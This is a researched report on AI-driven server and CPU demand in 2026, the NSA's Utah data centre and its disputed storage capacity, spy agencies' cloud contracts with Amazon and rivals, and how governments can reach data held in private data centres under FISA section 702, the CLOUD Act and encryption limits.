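By February 2026, AI developers were competing with cloud providers for ordinary x86 servers. Intel had unexpectedly run down its stock of CPUs and was looking to raise prices. The shortage lasted into the summer. In *Global server market, 2Q 2026*, an analysis from the Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) says server shipments were below expectations because memory, CPUs and chip substrates (the boards that connect a chip to the rest of the server) were scarce. Hsiao adds that AI agents have led cloud providers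 to shift purchases from servers full of accelerators towards servers built around CPUs.

### Who is forecasting what

AMD expected the server CPU market to grow by "strong double digits" in 2026, according to Wong and Patel. AMD sells these CPUs and was expanding its supply to take a larger share, so it had reason to encourage investors and customers to expect growth. But sales of ordinary servers have grown at least as fast. IDC's figures for the second quarter show that unit sales rose 17% from a year earlier and prices rose 34%, so revenue grew by about 56%, although much of the price increase was for memory.

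Intel has the same interest as AMD, but it has also raised its planned spending on factory tools for 2026 and given server chips priority over PC chips on its production lines. The decision to prioritize server chips is better evidence than a forecast because Intel will have given up PC sales for nothing if the demand proves temporary.

Nvidia now also competes in this market. Its newest CPU, Vera, is sold both with its GPUs and in servers without them. Nvidia, which has an interest in selling Vera, correctly argues that agents need CPUs to run code and simulations between calls to a model. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which carries the company's November release, lists AWS, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI, CoreWeave and Nebius among the customers. Some of these firms also design their own CPUs or buy x86 ones, so the list shows how short of processors they are,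 but it gives no quantities.

The longest-range forecast, from Semiconductor Engineering, is for about 48 million data-centre CPUs a year by 2030, up to 19 million of them Arm-based. That is growth of 13–14% a year from about 25.5 million in 2025. The forecast is based on the consultancy McKinsey's projections for data-centre power. It assumes that the number of chips will grow in proportion to power and that the top four hyperscalers will use Arm for half of their general-purpose CPUs. The total may be too low, because the article predates most of the demand from AI agents and assumes one CPU for every two GPUs.

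DIGITIMES and SemiAnalysis sell research, so they have less to gain from a high forecast than companies that sell chips, though both do better when the market is exciting. Hsiao forecast in August that server shipments would pass 5 million in the third quarter for the first time but would grow only 2.8% from the second, because suppliers could not make enough parts. While the shortage lasts, sales forecasts depend largely on how much suppliers can make.

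### Is the buying spreading out?

IDC's Stolarski says the notable change in the server market is "who is now buying", and names neoclouds, state-backed AI programmes and enterprises. The fall in the ODM Direct share is consistent with this. Nvidia's figures seem to fit even better, with ACIE revenue up 195% in the year to October 2026 and Hyperscale revenue up 71%.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, used the same argument in August to answer worries about an AI bubble. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...* (Estrada, 2026) quotes her as saying that buyers outside the Hyperscale group "will represent roughly half" of data-centre business. A supplier that depends on five customers is a riskier investment than one with hundreds, and Gizmodo suggests that Nvidia introduced the new categories to show investors that it was diversifying. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's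 chief executive, said that the business had grown large enough to need dividing up. Nvidia's next change was to move a large customer into Hyperscale. This made its sales look more concentrated, which counts against Gizmodo's explanation.

The 195% also depends heavily on the starting point. Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue was unusually high, at 69%, in the quarter to October 2025. A year later it was 56%, about the same as in early 2025, so the revised figures mostly show a return to an earlier level rather than a new kind of market. In the latest quarter, hyperscalers' purchases grew by 23%, compared with 18% for all other buyers.

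Neoclouds account for most of the broader demand. In the year to April 2026, Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds more than tripled, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, while ACIE as a whole grew by 74% on the figures published at the time. The rest of ACIE must therefore have grown by less than 74%, and its share of the data-centre business, which grew by 92%, must have fallen. CIO Dive reports that Nvidia's revenue from state programmes rose by more than 80%, across nearly 40 countries, which is probably no faster than its other sales.

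IDC's regional figures are similar. Server sales tripled in Canada and nearly doubled in Central and Eastern Europe, but from small amounts. US sales grew slightly faster than worldwide sales, raising the US share of server revenue from about 66% to 67%.

Ordinary companies' share of the number of servers sold may even be falling. Hsiao found that large American cloud providers bought 11.6% more servers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, while shipments from the brands fell by 5.6%, partly because enterprises balked at higher prices. This is consistent with IDC's finding that brands gained share over the year, because IDC counts revenue, and a brand that sells a few more $170,000 AI servers can lose many $13,000 orders and still increase its revenue. Hsiao expected the pattern to reverse in the third quarter, with purchases by the large cloud providers up only 1.7% and shipments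 from Dell, Supermicro and HPE up 5.8%.

Some of the new demand depends on the old buyers or on Nvidia itself. Kress pointed to more than $400 billion of venture capital for AI in the first half of 2026, about 70% of which goes on computing. Start-ups spend much of this money on renting computing capacity, and when they rent from Amazon or Microsoft, the chips count as a hyperscaler's purchase. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* lists hyperscalers running AI clouds among the sources of ACIE's growth, so the hyperscaler and ACIE categories each include some of the other's demand.

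Peddie also describes guarantees that Nvidia has given for its customers' data centres. Nvidia will cover up to $3.5 billion of lease obligations if certain AI clouds default, and up to $105 billion, in phases, for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease and fill with Nvidia's equipment. Without these guarantees, lenders and landlords would have asked the customers for more money up front or turned them away. Hyperscalers can mostly borrow on their own credit, so Nvidia's sales would probably become more concentrated among them again if it became less willing to give such guarantees.

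## Which data centres do security agencies run, and which do they rent?

American security agencies still own large data centres, and the best documented is the NSA's in Utah. Since 2013 they have also increasingly rented computing from private firms, especially Amazon, under contracts worth up to tens of billions of dollars. Amazon's plans for government AI would add more than ten times the Utah site's power.

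### What the NSA built in Utah

The Utah Data Center is at Camp Williams, a National Guard base 26 miles (42 km) south of Salt Lake City. The NSA runs it on behalf of the Director of National Intelligence, for several agencies to use.

The NSA's public account of what its Utah data centre was for changed within three years. The agency's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) presented it as a way to protect government networks from attack. By September 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden had revealed how much the NSA collects, the agency was saying that the centre would help it analyse metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, according to *Booting Up*, a report by the public broadcaster NPR. The journalist James Bamford had gone further in his *Wired* article *Utah Data Center* (2012), writing that the site would intercept, decode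 and keep large parts of the world's communications. Richard George, a retired NSA official, told the Associated Press that the centre was "just a big file cabinet" (McCombs, *US state home to new mega-warehouse for data*, 2013).

George and Bamford disagree less than they seem to, because analysts can search the data stored at the site from other NSA buildings. The site itself needed only 100 to 200 workers, mostly technicians who look after the power and cooling. Lonny Anderson, then the agency's chief information officer, told NPR that the NSA used to build a separate data store for each task and now wanted to combine them in one cloud. The agency also wanted a backup. In 2006, when most of its data was at its Maryland headquarters, a power failure put the agency out of action for three days.

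Only 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres) of the million-square-foot Utah Data Center is floor space for computers, according to Data Center Knowledge, which cites the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps planned 30 MW of power for the first phase and another 35 MW later. Lux Ex Umbra's *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a post on a blog about signals intelligence, points out that the NSA described this power as "technical load to the raised floor", which means IT power. News reports often mistake the 65 MW total for the demand of the whole site. Cooling and other overhead bring that demand to 90–95 MW, a PUE of about 1.4.

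Published costs for the NSA's Utah data centre range from $1.2 billion to $2 billion. The lowest figure is the value of the construction contract that the government awarded in September 2010, according to Nextgov's *Construction Begins on Mega NSA Data Center* (2011). Reuters reported $1.5 billion when work started in January 2011 (International Business Times' *Data security center in Utah targets cyberspace*), McCombs $1.7 billion and Bamford $2 billion. The best figure is probably $1.5 billion, because the Pentagon's construction accounts still listed that amount after the site was completed in May 2014. Construction accounts don't normally include the cost of computers.

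The NSA had hoped to open the site in the autumn of 2013. Ten electrical failures in 13 months destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fox News' *Meltdowns hobble NSA's massive data center* (2015) summarises. A team of Army engineers blamed builders for skipping quality checks to save time, as KSL's *Electrical failures confirmed at NSA data center* reported.

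### Five zettabytes or ten exabytes?

The site's storage capacity is classified, and public estimates differ by a factor of more than 300,000. An exabyte is a million terabytes, a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes and a yottabyte is a thousand zettabytes.

| Who made the estimate | Exabytes |
|---|---|
| Gary Herbert, governor of Utah, and James Bamford | 1,000,000 (a yottabyte) |
| William Binney, former NSA technical director, to reporters | 5,000 (five zettabytes) |
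| Binney, in a legal declaration of September 2012 | Tens |
| Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive | 12 |
| Lux Ex Umbra | 7–10 |
| Paul Vixie, internet engineer | Under 3 |

Binney's figure of five zettabytes became the best known. He told NPR that this much storage would hold about a century of the world's phone calls and emails (Berkes, 2013, *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm*). Two days later, National Geographic's *The NSA Data* (2013) repeated the figure as fact.

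The five-zettabyte figure can't have been right in 2013. The densest racks on the market then held about 2.5 petabytes (2,500 terabytes) each, so five zettabytes would have filled 2 million racks. At 25 square feet per rack, including aisles, those racks would have needed 50 million square feet, 500 times the area of the data halls.

The power supply also rules out five zettabytes of storage. Kahle estimated that large disk stores used 4.2 MW of IT power per exabyte. At that rate, five zettabytes would have needed 21 GW, over 300 times what the NSA could deliver to the halls and nearly twice the peak demand of New York City.

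DSHR's Blog (2013) cites Kahle's estimate that 272 petabytes of storage would cost about $27 million, or roughly $100,000 per petabyte. At that price, five zettabytes would have cost $500 billion, and a yottabyte would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world produced in a year.

All three tests are consistent with about ten exabytes. At 25–30 square feet per rack, the halls have room for 3,300 to 4,000 racks, which would hold 8–10 exabytes. The 30 MW available at the opening would run about 7 exabytes of storage, and the full 65 MW about 15. Ten exabytes of disks would have cost about $1 billion. Kahle's estimate of 12 exabytes assumed 10,000 racks at only 10 square feet each (Silicon Valley Watcher's *Blueprints reveal NSA's Utah mega storage center is not quite so mega*) and 1.2 petabytes per rack (Dice Insights' *Blueprints show limits to NSA mega datacenter* (2013)). He allowed too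 little space per rack but also assumed less storage in each, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

Anderson warned against working out capacity from floor area, and Bamford suggested that advanced compression might let the NSA store more than outsiders expect. Both points could be true, but they don't make five zettabytes plausible. Storing that much would require compressing the data about 500-fold, and encrypted messages barely compress at all. Tape takes less space and power than disk, and Lux Ex Umbra calculates that giving it half the floor space would raise the total to about 25 exabytes. However, it describes such heavy use of tape as unlikely and suggests 15–20 exabytes as a plausible upper limit. Binney's legal declaration is much closer to these figures than to what he told reporters. Lux Ex Umbra suggests that his larger numbers may have referred to future growth.

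Even the lower estimates would leave room for decades of phone calls. By Kahle's figures, a year of recordings of every phone call in the United States takes up 272 petabytes, so ten exabytes could hold 37 years of them. Lux Ex Umbra found no sign that the NSA was storing Americans' calls in this way, but concluded that spy agencies with big budgets could soon afford to keep much of what people say and write.

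The site's capacity has probably grown since, but more slowly than people expected. The largest disks in 2026 hold only about ten times as much as the 4-terabyte disks of 2013. They would hold over 1,000 times as much if disk capacity had kept growing tenfold every four years or so, as it had before. If the NSA has replaced its disks and kept the same number, the site could hold around 100 exabytes.

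Water records suggest that this NSA data centre does not run at full power. The NSA expected it to use 1.7 million gallons a day at full load, or 620 million a year. Grist reports that it used about a fifth of that, 126 million gallons (480 million litres), in the year to September 2025. Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* gives 128 million for the year to May 2022, so there is no sign of growth. Lux Ex Umbra's rule is that each "ton" of cooling (3.5 kilowatts) uses two gallons of water an hour. At that rate, 126 million gallons a year would remove an average of about 25 MW of heat. The real load could be higher if the site uses cold outside air in winter or recycles its water.

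### How it compares with the largest private site

At full capacity the Utah site would have 65 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, the largest private AI site, has 1,246 MW, or about 19 times as much.

The NSA's Utah data centre was large when it was designed, with several times the 13.5 MW that Hamilton and his colleagues had used in 2008 as their example of a big data centre. Private firms have since built far larger sites, and no agency is known to have matched them.

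That doesn't mean that one company has 19 times the computing power of the NSA, because Utah was built mainly to store data and Colossus 2 to train and run AI, so comparing their megawatts doesn't show how much computing each can do. The NSA also has centres in Hawaii, Colorado, Texas, Georgia and Maryland. In 2013 it started another at its headquarters, two-thirds the size of Utah, and it designs code-breaking supercomputers in a building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Nobody outside government can work out the total power of these sites, because the agency has published figures for so few of them, and any total would also leave out the computing it rents.

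### The CIA hires Amazon

The CIA was the first American spy agency to rent a cloud on a large scale. In June 2012 it asked providers to build it a "custom clone" of a public cloud, as Wheeler (2013) put it in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, a court ruling on the contract. Under the terms described in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a decision by GAO, the office that hears contract disputes, the provider would install and run the clone on government premises. It would manage the network, storage and servers, while the agencies managed their own data and programs.

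Amazon won the CIA's cloud contract in February 2013, although the CIA put Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million. The CIA thought Amazon's better technology was worth the higher price. IBM's proposed system did not seem able to add servers automatically when an agency's own programs needed them. IBM protested, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) agreed with part of its complaint, but a court ruled that IBM had never had a chance of winning and let Amazon keep the contract. *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013) noted that Amazon's executives had argued that a private cloud inside a customer's data centre was not really a cloud, a position the company had to drop to take the work.

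Much larger contracts followed:

| Customer and contract | Award | Providers | Length | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, C2S | February 2013 | Amazon | Up to 10 years | $600 million in the base period |
| CIA, C2E | November 2020 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | 15 years | "Tens of billions" |
| NSA, WildandStormy | July 2021, again in April 2022 | Amazon | Up to 10 years | $10 billion |
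| Pentagon, JWCC | December 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | To 2028 | $9 billion |

The CIA's second contract covers all 17 intelligence agencies of the time, and the five firms compete for each order. When it began, only Amazon was approved to handle data at every level of secrecy, according to Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020). The other four firms could not compete for top-secret work until they had built their own facilities and had them cleared, so Amazon kept its advantage for some time after its monopoly formally ended.

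The NSA chose a single provider anyway. Microsoft protested and GAO sided with it, but the NSA re-evaluated both bids and chose Amazon again (Washington Technology, *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon*, 2022). SiliconANGLE (2021) links the contract to the NSA's effort to modernise its main classified data store, which still ran on the agency's own premises in 2020. That store is probably a descendant of the cloud Anderson described in 2013. If so, the NSA began moving part of it to Amazon less than ten years after building a $1.5 billion facility for it.

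The Pentagon first tried to give all its cloud work to Microsoft, but dropped that plan after a long legal fight with Amazon. It later signed a joint contract with four firms (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*), which covers everything from unclassified to top-secret work. The values in the table are ceilings, and spending can fall well short of them. By August 2025 the Pentagon had ordered just over $3 billion of work under the contract's $9 billion ceiling, or about $1.1 billion a year (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*).

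On 8 September 2026 the Pentagon invited offers for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, about twice that annual rate (Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). Officials had said they wanted to open the programme to more providers, but the invitation is limited to American hyperscalers. Smaller firms will probably have to sell through the hyperscalers' online marketplaces.

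Two awards from June 2026 show that the established firms remain ahead. The Navy placed orders with all four companies under the joint contract (ExecutiveBiz, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*), and the Department of Homeland Security gave Amazon a contract worth up to $2.56 billion (Edwards 2026, *AWS Lands Potential $2.6B DHS Cumulus Cloud Acquisition Contract*).

### Inside a classified cloud region

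A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit. Amazon opened its first region for top-secret data in 2014, one for secret data in 2017 and a second top-secret one in 2021. These regions use largely the same software as Amazon's public cloud but differ in their buildings, networks, staff and approvals.

The building, like the NSA's own halls in Utah, has to meet the government's standard for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), with strict control over who enters. The network has no connection to the public internet. Users reach it over the government's classified networks, and the provider brings in software updates through transfer points that check what passes. Encryption and software barriers keep each agency's data separate. The provider's staff who run the machines must be American citizens with a security clearance.

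For accreditation, inspectors approve the building and security specialists test the computer system. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorisation to operate. New cloud services also need approval, so they usually reach the classified regions later than the public ones. The Pentagon sorts cloud services by "impact level". Level 2 is for public or nearly public information, levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 is for secret data. Top-secret work has separate rules.

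Staffing rules are looser for systems below the secret level. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems holding sensitive unclassified data. Americans with clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands, often without the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the report.

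### Capacity for AI, and data centres on federal land

On 24 November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, with construction to start in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 GW across its top-secret, secret and GovCloud regions. That is 20 times the Utah site's capacity if Amazon meant IT power, or 14 times if it meant total power. Amazon did not say how much would go to spy agencies, and GovCloud handles only unclassified work, so the classified part could be much smaller than 1.3 GW.

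The government is also offering its own land to private developers. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited developers to lease land on five bases. The developers would pay for these data centres and could fill them with commercial customers, so a data centre on a military base may not serve the military. Oak Ridge, where the NSA already has a supercomputer building, could end up with both government and commercial data centres.

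### Allies, Russia and China

Two of America's closest intelligence partners have also hired Amazon. In July 2024 Australia said it would spend at least A$2 billion over a decade on a top-secret cloud, for which Amazon would build three data centres at undisclosed locations. Britain made no announcement, but the Financial Times reported in October 2021 that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, the country's three main intelligence agencies, had signed a contract with Amazon. Experts thought it might be worth £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. The data would stay in Britain.

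Russia has disclosed one large military computer, at the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow. It has 236 petabytes of storage, about 3% of the low estimates for the Utah data centre in 2013. But it is used to model armed conflicts, so it is a poor guide to how much intercepted data Russia's spy agencies keep or where they keep it. Even less is public about the data centres of China's security agencies. There are no official figures for their power, floor space or storage to compare with those for Utah.

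The lack of detail about the Chinese and Russian sites does not show that they are small. Almost everything in this account of the American sites comes from contractors' briefings, lawsuits between rival bidders and the records of a city water department. China and Russia release far fewer such documents, so outsiders would know as little about a large site there as about a small one.

### Is renting a good idea?

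Agencies rent mainly because they expect it to be faster and cheaper. The CIA's contract required the provider to have the service running within 270 days, whereas the Utah data centre took 44 months from contract to completion. This comparison overstates how much faster renting is, because the CIA already had buildings for the machines. Still, a provider with a working design and a supply of servers can add capacity much faster than an agency that has to ask Congress for money and then find a builder.

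The cost argument for renting is weaker than it seems. Much of a public cloud's saving comes from pooling customers whose busy times differ. If 17 agencies had the same pattern of demand as the 100 companies in the earlier example, sharing servers would keep the machines about 80% busy instead of 50%. But the agencies could get the same gain by sharing a cloud that the government owned. A classified region also can't borrow idle servers from the public cloud, so the provider has to keep spare ones and charge for them. The government can't easily match the provider's software or its discounts on hardware. No public figures compare the full cost of renting with that of owning.

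AI has strengthened the argument for renting. The newest accelerators are scarce, and an agency that wanted its own would have to compete for chips and engineers with the largest cloud firms, from which it could rent instead. The Pentagon's 2026 invitation lists AI among its aims.

The main objection to renting is that an agency can become dependent on its provider. Moving ten exabytes to another provider over a link of one terabit per second would take about two and a half years, and programs written for one provider's tools may need rewriting. To limit this dependence, the 2026 invitation requires standard formats for moving data and programs out. Google, one of the firms that gained from the CIA's choice of several providers, has argued that this choice prevents lock-in. That is partly true, but having several providers helps only if an agency spreads its work among them or keeps its programs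 easy to move.

The NSA also depends on Amazon more than Amazon depends on the NSA. The agency would struggle to replace Amazon, but its contract is worth at most $1 billion a year on average, about 0.5% of AWS's sales at their current rate. Providers can withdraw their services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. An American agency with a dedicated region and a ten-year contract is much better protected, but it still relies on the provider's staff to keep the system running.

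Renting also makes it less clear who is responsible for what. The CIA's first contract initially required a promise that all software supplied would be virus-free, but Amazon negotiated to limit the promise to software it had developed itself. GAO thought this was an important concession, while the court agreed with the CIA that the clause was redundant. For its second contract, the CIA published none of the documents and would not confirm how many firms had won or which ones (Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*).

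Agency-owned sites are secretive, but outsiders can tell who owns them. Anyone can ask the city of Bluffdale, Utah, how much water the NSA uses there. When an agency rents space in a building that Amazon owns, the water, power and planning records may carry only Amazon's name, and lists of private data centres may count the building as commercial capacity. But renting can also make information public, because firms that lose a contract can sue. The dispute over the CIA's first cloud produced a 13,048-page court record and a public ruling that gave both bidders' prices, which is more than the NSA has ever disclosed about its computers in Utah.

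## When can a state reach data held in a private data centre?

A state can usually get data from a private data centre if the operator can read the data and has to obey that state's courts. The location of the servers matters much less. In the United States, police normally need a judge's approval to read a particular person's emails, but intelligence agencies can collect a foreigner's emails without such approval. Agencies have also copied data from the cables between data centres without telling the operator. Encryption can keep stored data unreadable in all these cases if only the customer has the keys.

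### Orders for one person's data

American investigators normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of someone's emails. A judge grants one if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For records such as the account holder's name, a lesser court order or a subpoena is enough. Intelligence agencies can instead apply to a secret court, which Congress created in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. They must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and the judge usually hears only from the government.

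Providers can hand over only the data they hold. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the online community anoni.net, compares the messaging service Signal with Apple. When a grand jury subpoenaed Signal in October 2026, it could supply only the dates when an account was created and last connected. Apple's list of what a FISA order can require includes photos, email and device backups.

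### Section 702 and its 350,000 targets

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removed the need for individual court orders when the target is a foreigner outside the United States. Each year, the government asks the secret court to approve broad categories of intelligence, such as counterterrorism, and general rules for collecting it. The agencies then choose the targets themselves. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), almost four times the 89,138 that *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) gives for 2013.

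An analyst starts with a "selector", such as the target's email address. In "downstream" collection, also known as PRISM, the government sends the selector to a provider such as Google, which must turn over all messages to or from that address. In "upstream" collection, equipment searches for the same selectors in traffic on the main internet cables into and out of the country. Upstream collection brought in about 85 million items in 2021. Goitein cites the oversight board's finding that this was a small percentage of the total, which means that most of the data comes from providers.

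The agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from these targets. The FBI searched for Americans in this data 7,413 times in 2025, down from 57,094 in 2023, though in 2024 it failed to track the searches that agents made with one of its tools. Privacy groups want agencies to get a warrant for such searches, but a 2024 proposal to require one failed in the House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212. Even under that proposal, agencies could search for a foreigner's messages without a warrant.

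### Can the landlord be made to help?

Until 2024, section 702 covered phone companies, email and cloud services, and other "communication service" providers with access to people's messages. In 2022 the secret court ruled that a company challenging an order was none of these, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The published rulings hide the company's name and business, but The Intercept (2024) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen told the Senate it was a data centre.

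In April 2024 Congress renewed section 702 for two years and extended it to "any other service provider" with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. Congress exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodation such as hotels.

The law firm ZwillGen had objected before the vote. Its *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024) points out that a company would no longer need to provide a communication service to be covered, only have access to the equipment. The definition would cover colocation firms and could also cover office landlords, cleaning contractors and delivery staff. ZwillGen argued that if Congress had to exempt coffee shops, the definition must be very broad.

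At the Abilene site, the old definition might have covered only Oracle, which runs the servers, and OpenAI, which uses them. The new one could also cover Crusoe, which runs the building. A landlord normally can't log in to a tenant's servers, but it could let an agency attach equipment to the cables, and the tenant might never find out. If the tenant encrypts its traffic, the agency would mostly collect data it couldn't read.

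Attorney General Garland (2024) told the Senate that the change was "technical" and "narrowly tailored". An attached letter promised that the Justice Department would use the new definition only for the type of company in the court case, and said the number of such companies was "extremely small". The department would name them to Congress in secret and report every six months. The letter said the wording was broad to avoid alerting foreign adversaries to how the agencies collect data. It also correctly said that targeting anyone inside the United States would remain illegal, but that doesn't limit who can be forced to help. Senator Ron Wyden replied that the promise was "worth nothing" because it did not bind even the administration that made it.

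The Justice Department told the oversight board that it has kept its promise. The board's staff published that assurance in April 2026 but cited no independent check, and the board had too few members to vote on the report. There is no public evidence that the government has broken the promise. Senator Mark Warner, who had pledged to narrow the definition, proposed an amendment later in 2024, but Congress dropped it. Goitein argues that Congress could limit the new category to cloud data centres. Since senators have revealed that data centres were the purpose, secrecy is no longer a good reason for the broad wording.

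### The law lapses, but collection continues

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a long renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it for three more years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026), but the Senate accepted only an extension to 12 June. The Senate tried and failed to extend it again on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined Democrats in voting against the extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House rejected a short extension on 11 June.

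The secret court had approved another year of collection in March, and the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants section 702 reformed, calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that until the approval ends, providers must obey existing orders and are still protected from customers' lawsuits. A provider could challenge an order, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

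If Congress passes nothing by then, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages they collect inside the United States. They could hardly get orders for 350,000 people, and many targets would not meet the probable-cause test. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence, such as an executive order.

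Supporters of the intelligence agencies hope to revive section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes a warning from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, that if this fails it will be "a very different 702". More than 25 civil-society groups oppose using the defence bill, and a rival bill would require warrants and narrow the definition of a provider. Congress had not decided by 18 November.

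### Data stored in another country

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled on the case. The act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Prosecutors still need a warrant for the contents of messages.

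A state's access therefore depends mainly on who controls the data. If a company's staff in Virginia can copy a file from its servers in Frankfurt, an American court can order them to do so. A European company that does business in the United States may also fall under American jurisdiction.

Such orders can conflict with local law. Under the EU's data protection rules, a foreign court order is not in itself enough to justify sending personal data abroad, so a provider could break European law by obeying or American law by refusing. The CLOUD Act partly addresses this through agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. Britain and Australia have signed them. A provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would break the law of a country with an agreement. If the order would break any other country's law, the provider has to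 rely on the judge being willing to weigh that law.

### Copying data between Google's own sites

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ were secretly copying data as it travelled between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. According to one NSA document, this yielded 181 million new records in 30 days. Large operators constantly copy data between sites so that a failure at one doesn't destroy the data. Google encrypted the connection between a user and its servers, but treated the links between its own sites as private and left them unencrypted.

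The agencies made the copies outside the United States. Goitein notes that FISA doesn't cover most surveillance abroad unless the surveillance deliberately targets Americans, so the secret court has no role in it. The end of section 702 would not affect this kind of collection.

Google was already encrypting the links when the story appeared, and Yahoo promised to do the same. A tap on those links would now collect mostly unreadable data. An agency that wants the contents has to break into the operator's systems or make the operator help.

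### What encryption can and can't stop

Suppose a hospital encrypts its scans on its own computers and uploads them without the key. The cloud provider can give a government the encrypted files, but neither of them can read the files without the key. The provider can also hand over metadata, such as who opened the account, how large the files are and when somebody last used them. If the hospital loses the key, it cannot read the uploaded scans either.

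Cloud companies also sell "customer-managed keys", which often protect data less than the name suggests. The customer decides when to replace or cancel a key, but the key may be stored in the provider's own system, where the provider's servers can use it. A court could then order the provider to decrypt the data with that key.

Now suppose the hospital asks an AI model in the cloud to look for tumours. The servers have to decrypt the scans before the model can read them, so somebody who controls those servers may be able to copy the scans. A chatbot has the same problem. Encryption protects a question on its way to the data centre, but the model needs the readable text to answer it.

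| How the customer uses the cloud | What the operator could hand over |
|---|---|
| Stores files, and the operator has the keys | Contents and metadata |
| Stores files, and only the customer has the keys | Unreadable files and metadata |
| Runs ordinary programs or AI on the data | Contents during processing, and metadata |
| Runs them in encrypted memory | Metadata, and contents only if the protection fails |

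Confidential computing, the technique in the last row, keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. Before sending the decryption key, the customer's computer can check that the server is running the right program. This makes it harder for a provider's staff to look at the data. But in 2025 university researchers defeated several versions with cheap devices that they connected to the server's memory. Their attacks required physical access to the server, which a data centre's operator has. Mathematicians have found ways to compute on data without decrypting it, but these are far too slow for large AI models.

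### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A state can also be the customer, and the operator may then have to decide whether to keep serving it. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to the Israeli business site CTech, the unit's unofficial motto was "a million calls an hour". The recordings were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

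Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. In May 2025 it said that it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a new review.

The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, contracts, emails and messages, but did not listen to any calls. These records showed that Israel's defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, and so supported parts of the Guardian's report. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company had never accessed the ministry's content.

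On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft based the decision on its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It did not end all its work for Israel, and GeekWire reports that its cybersecurity services there continued.

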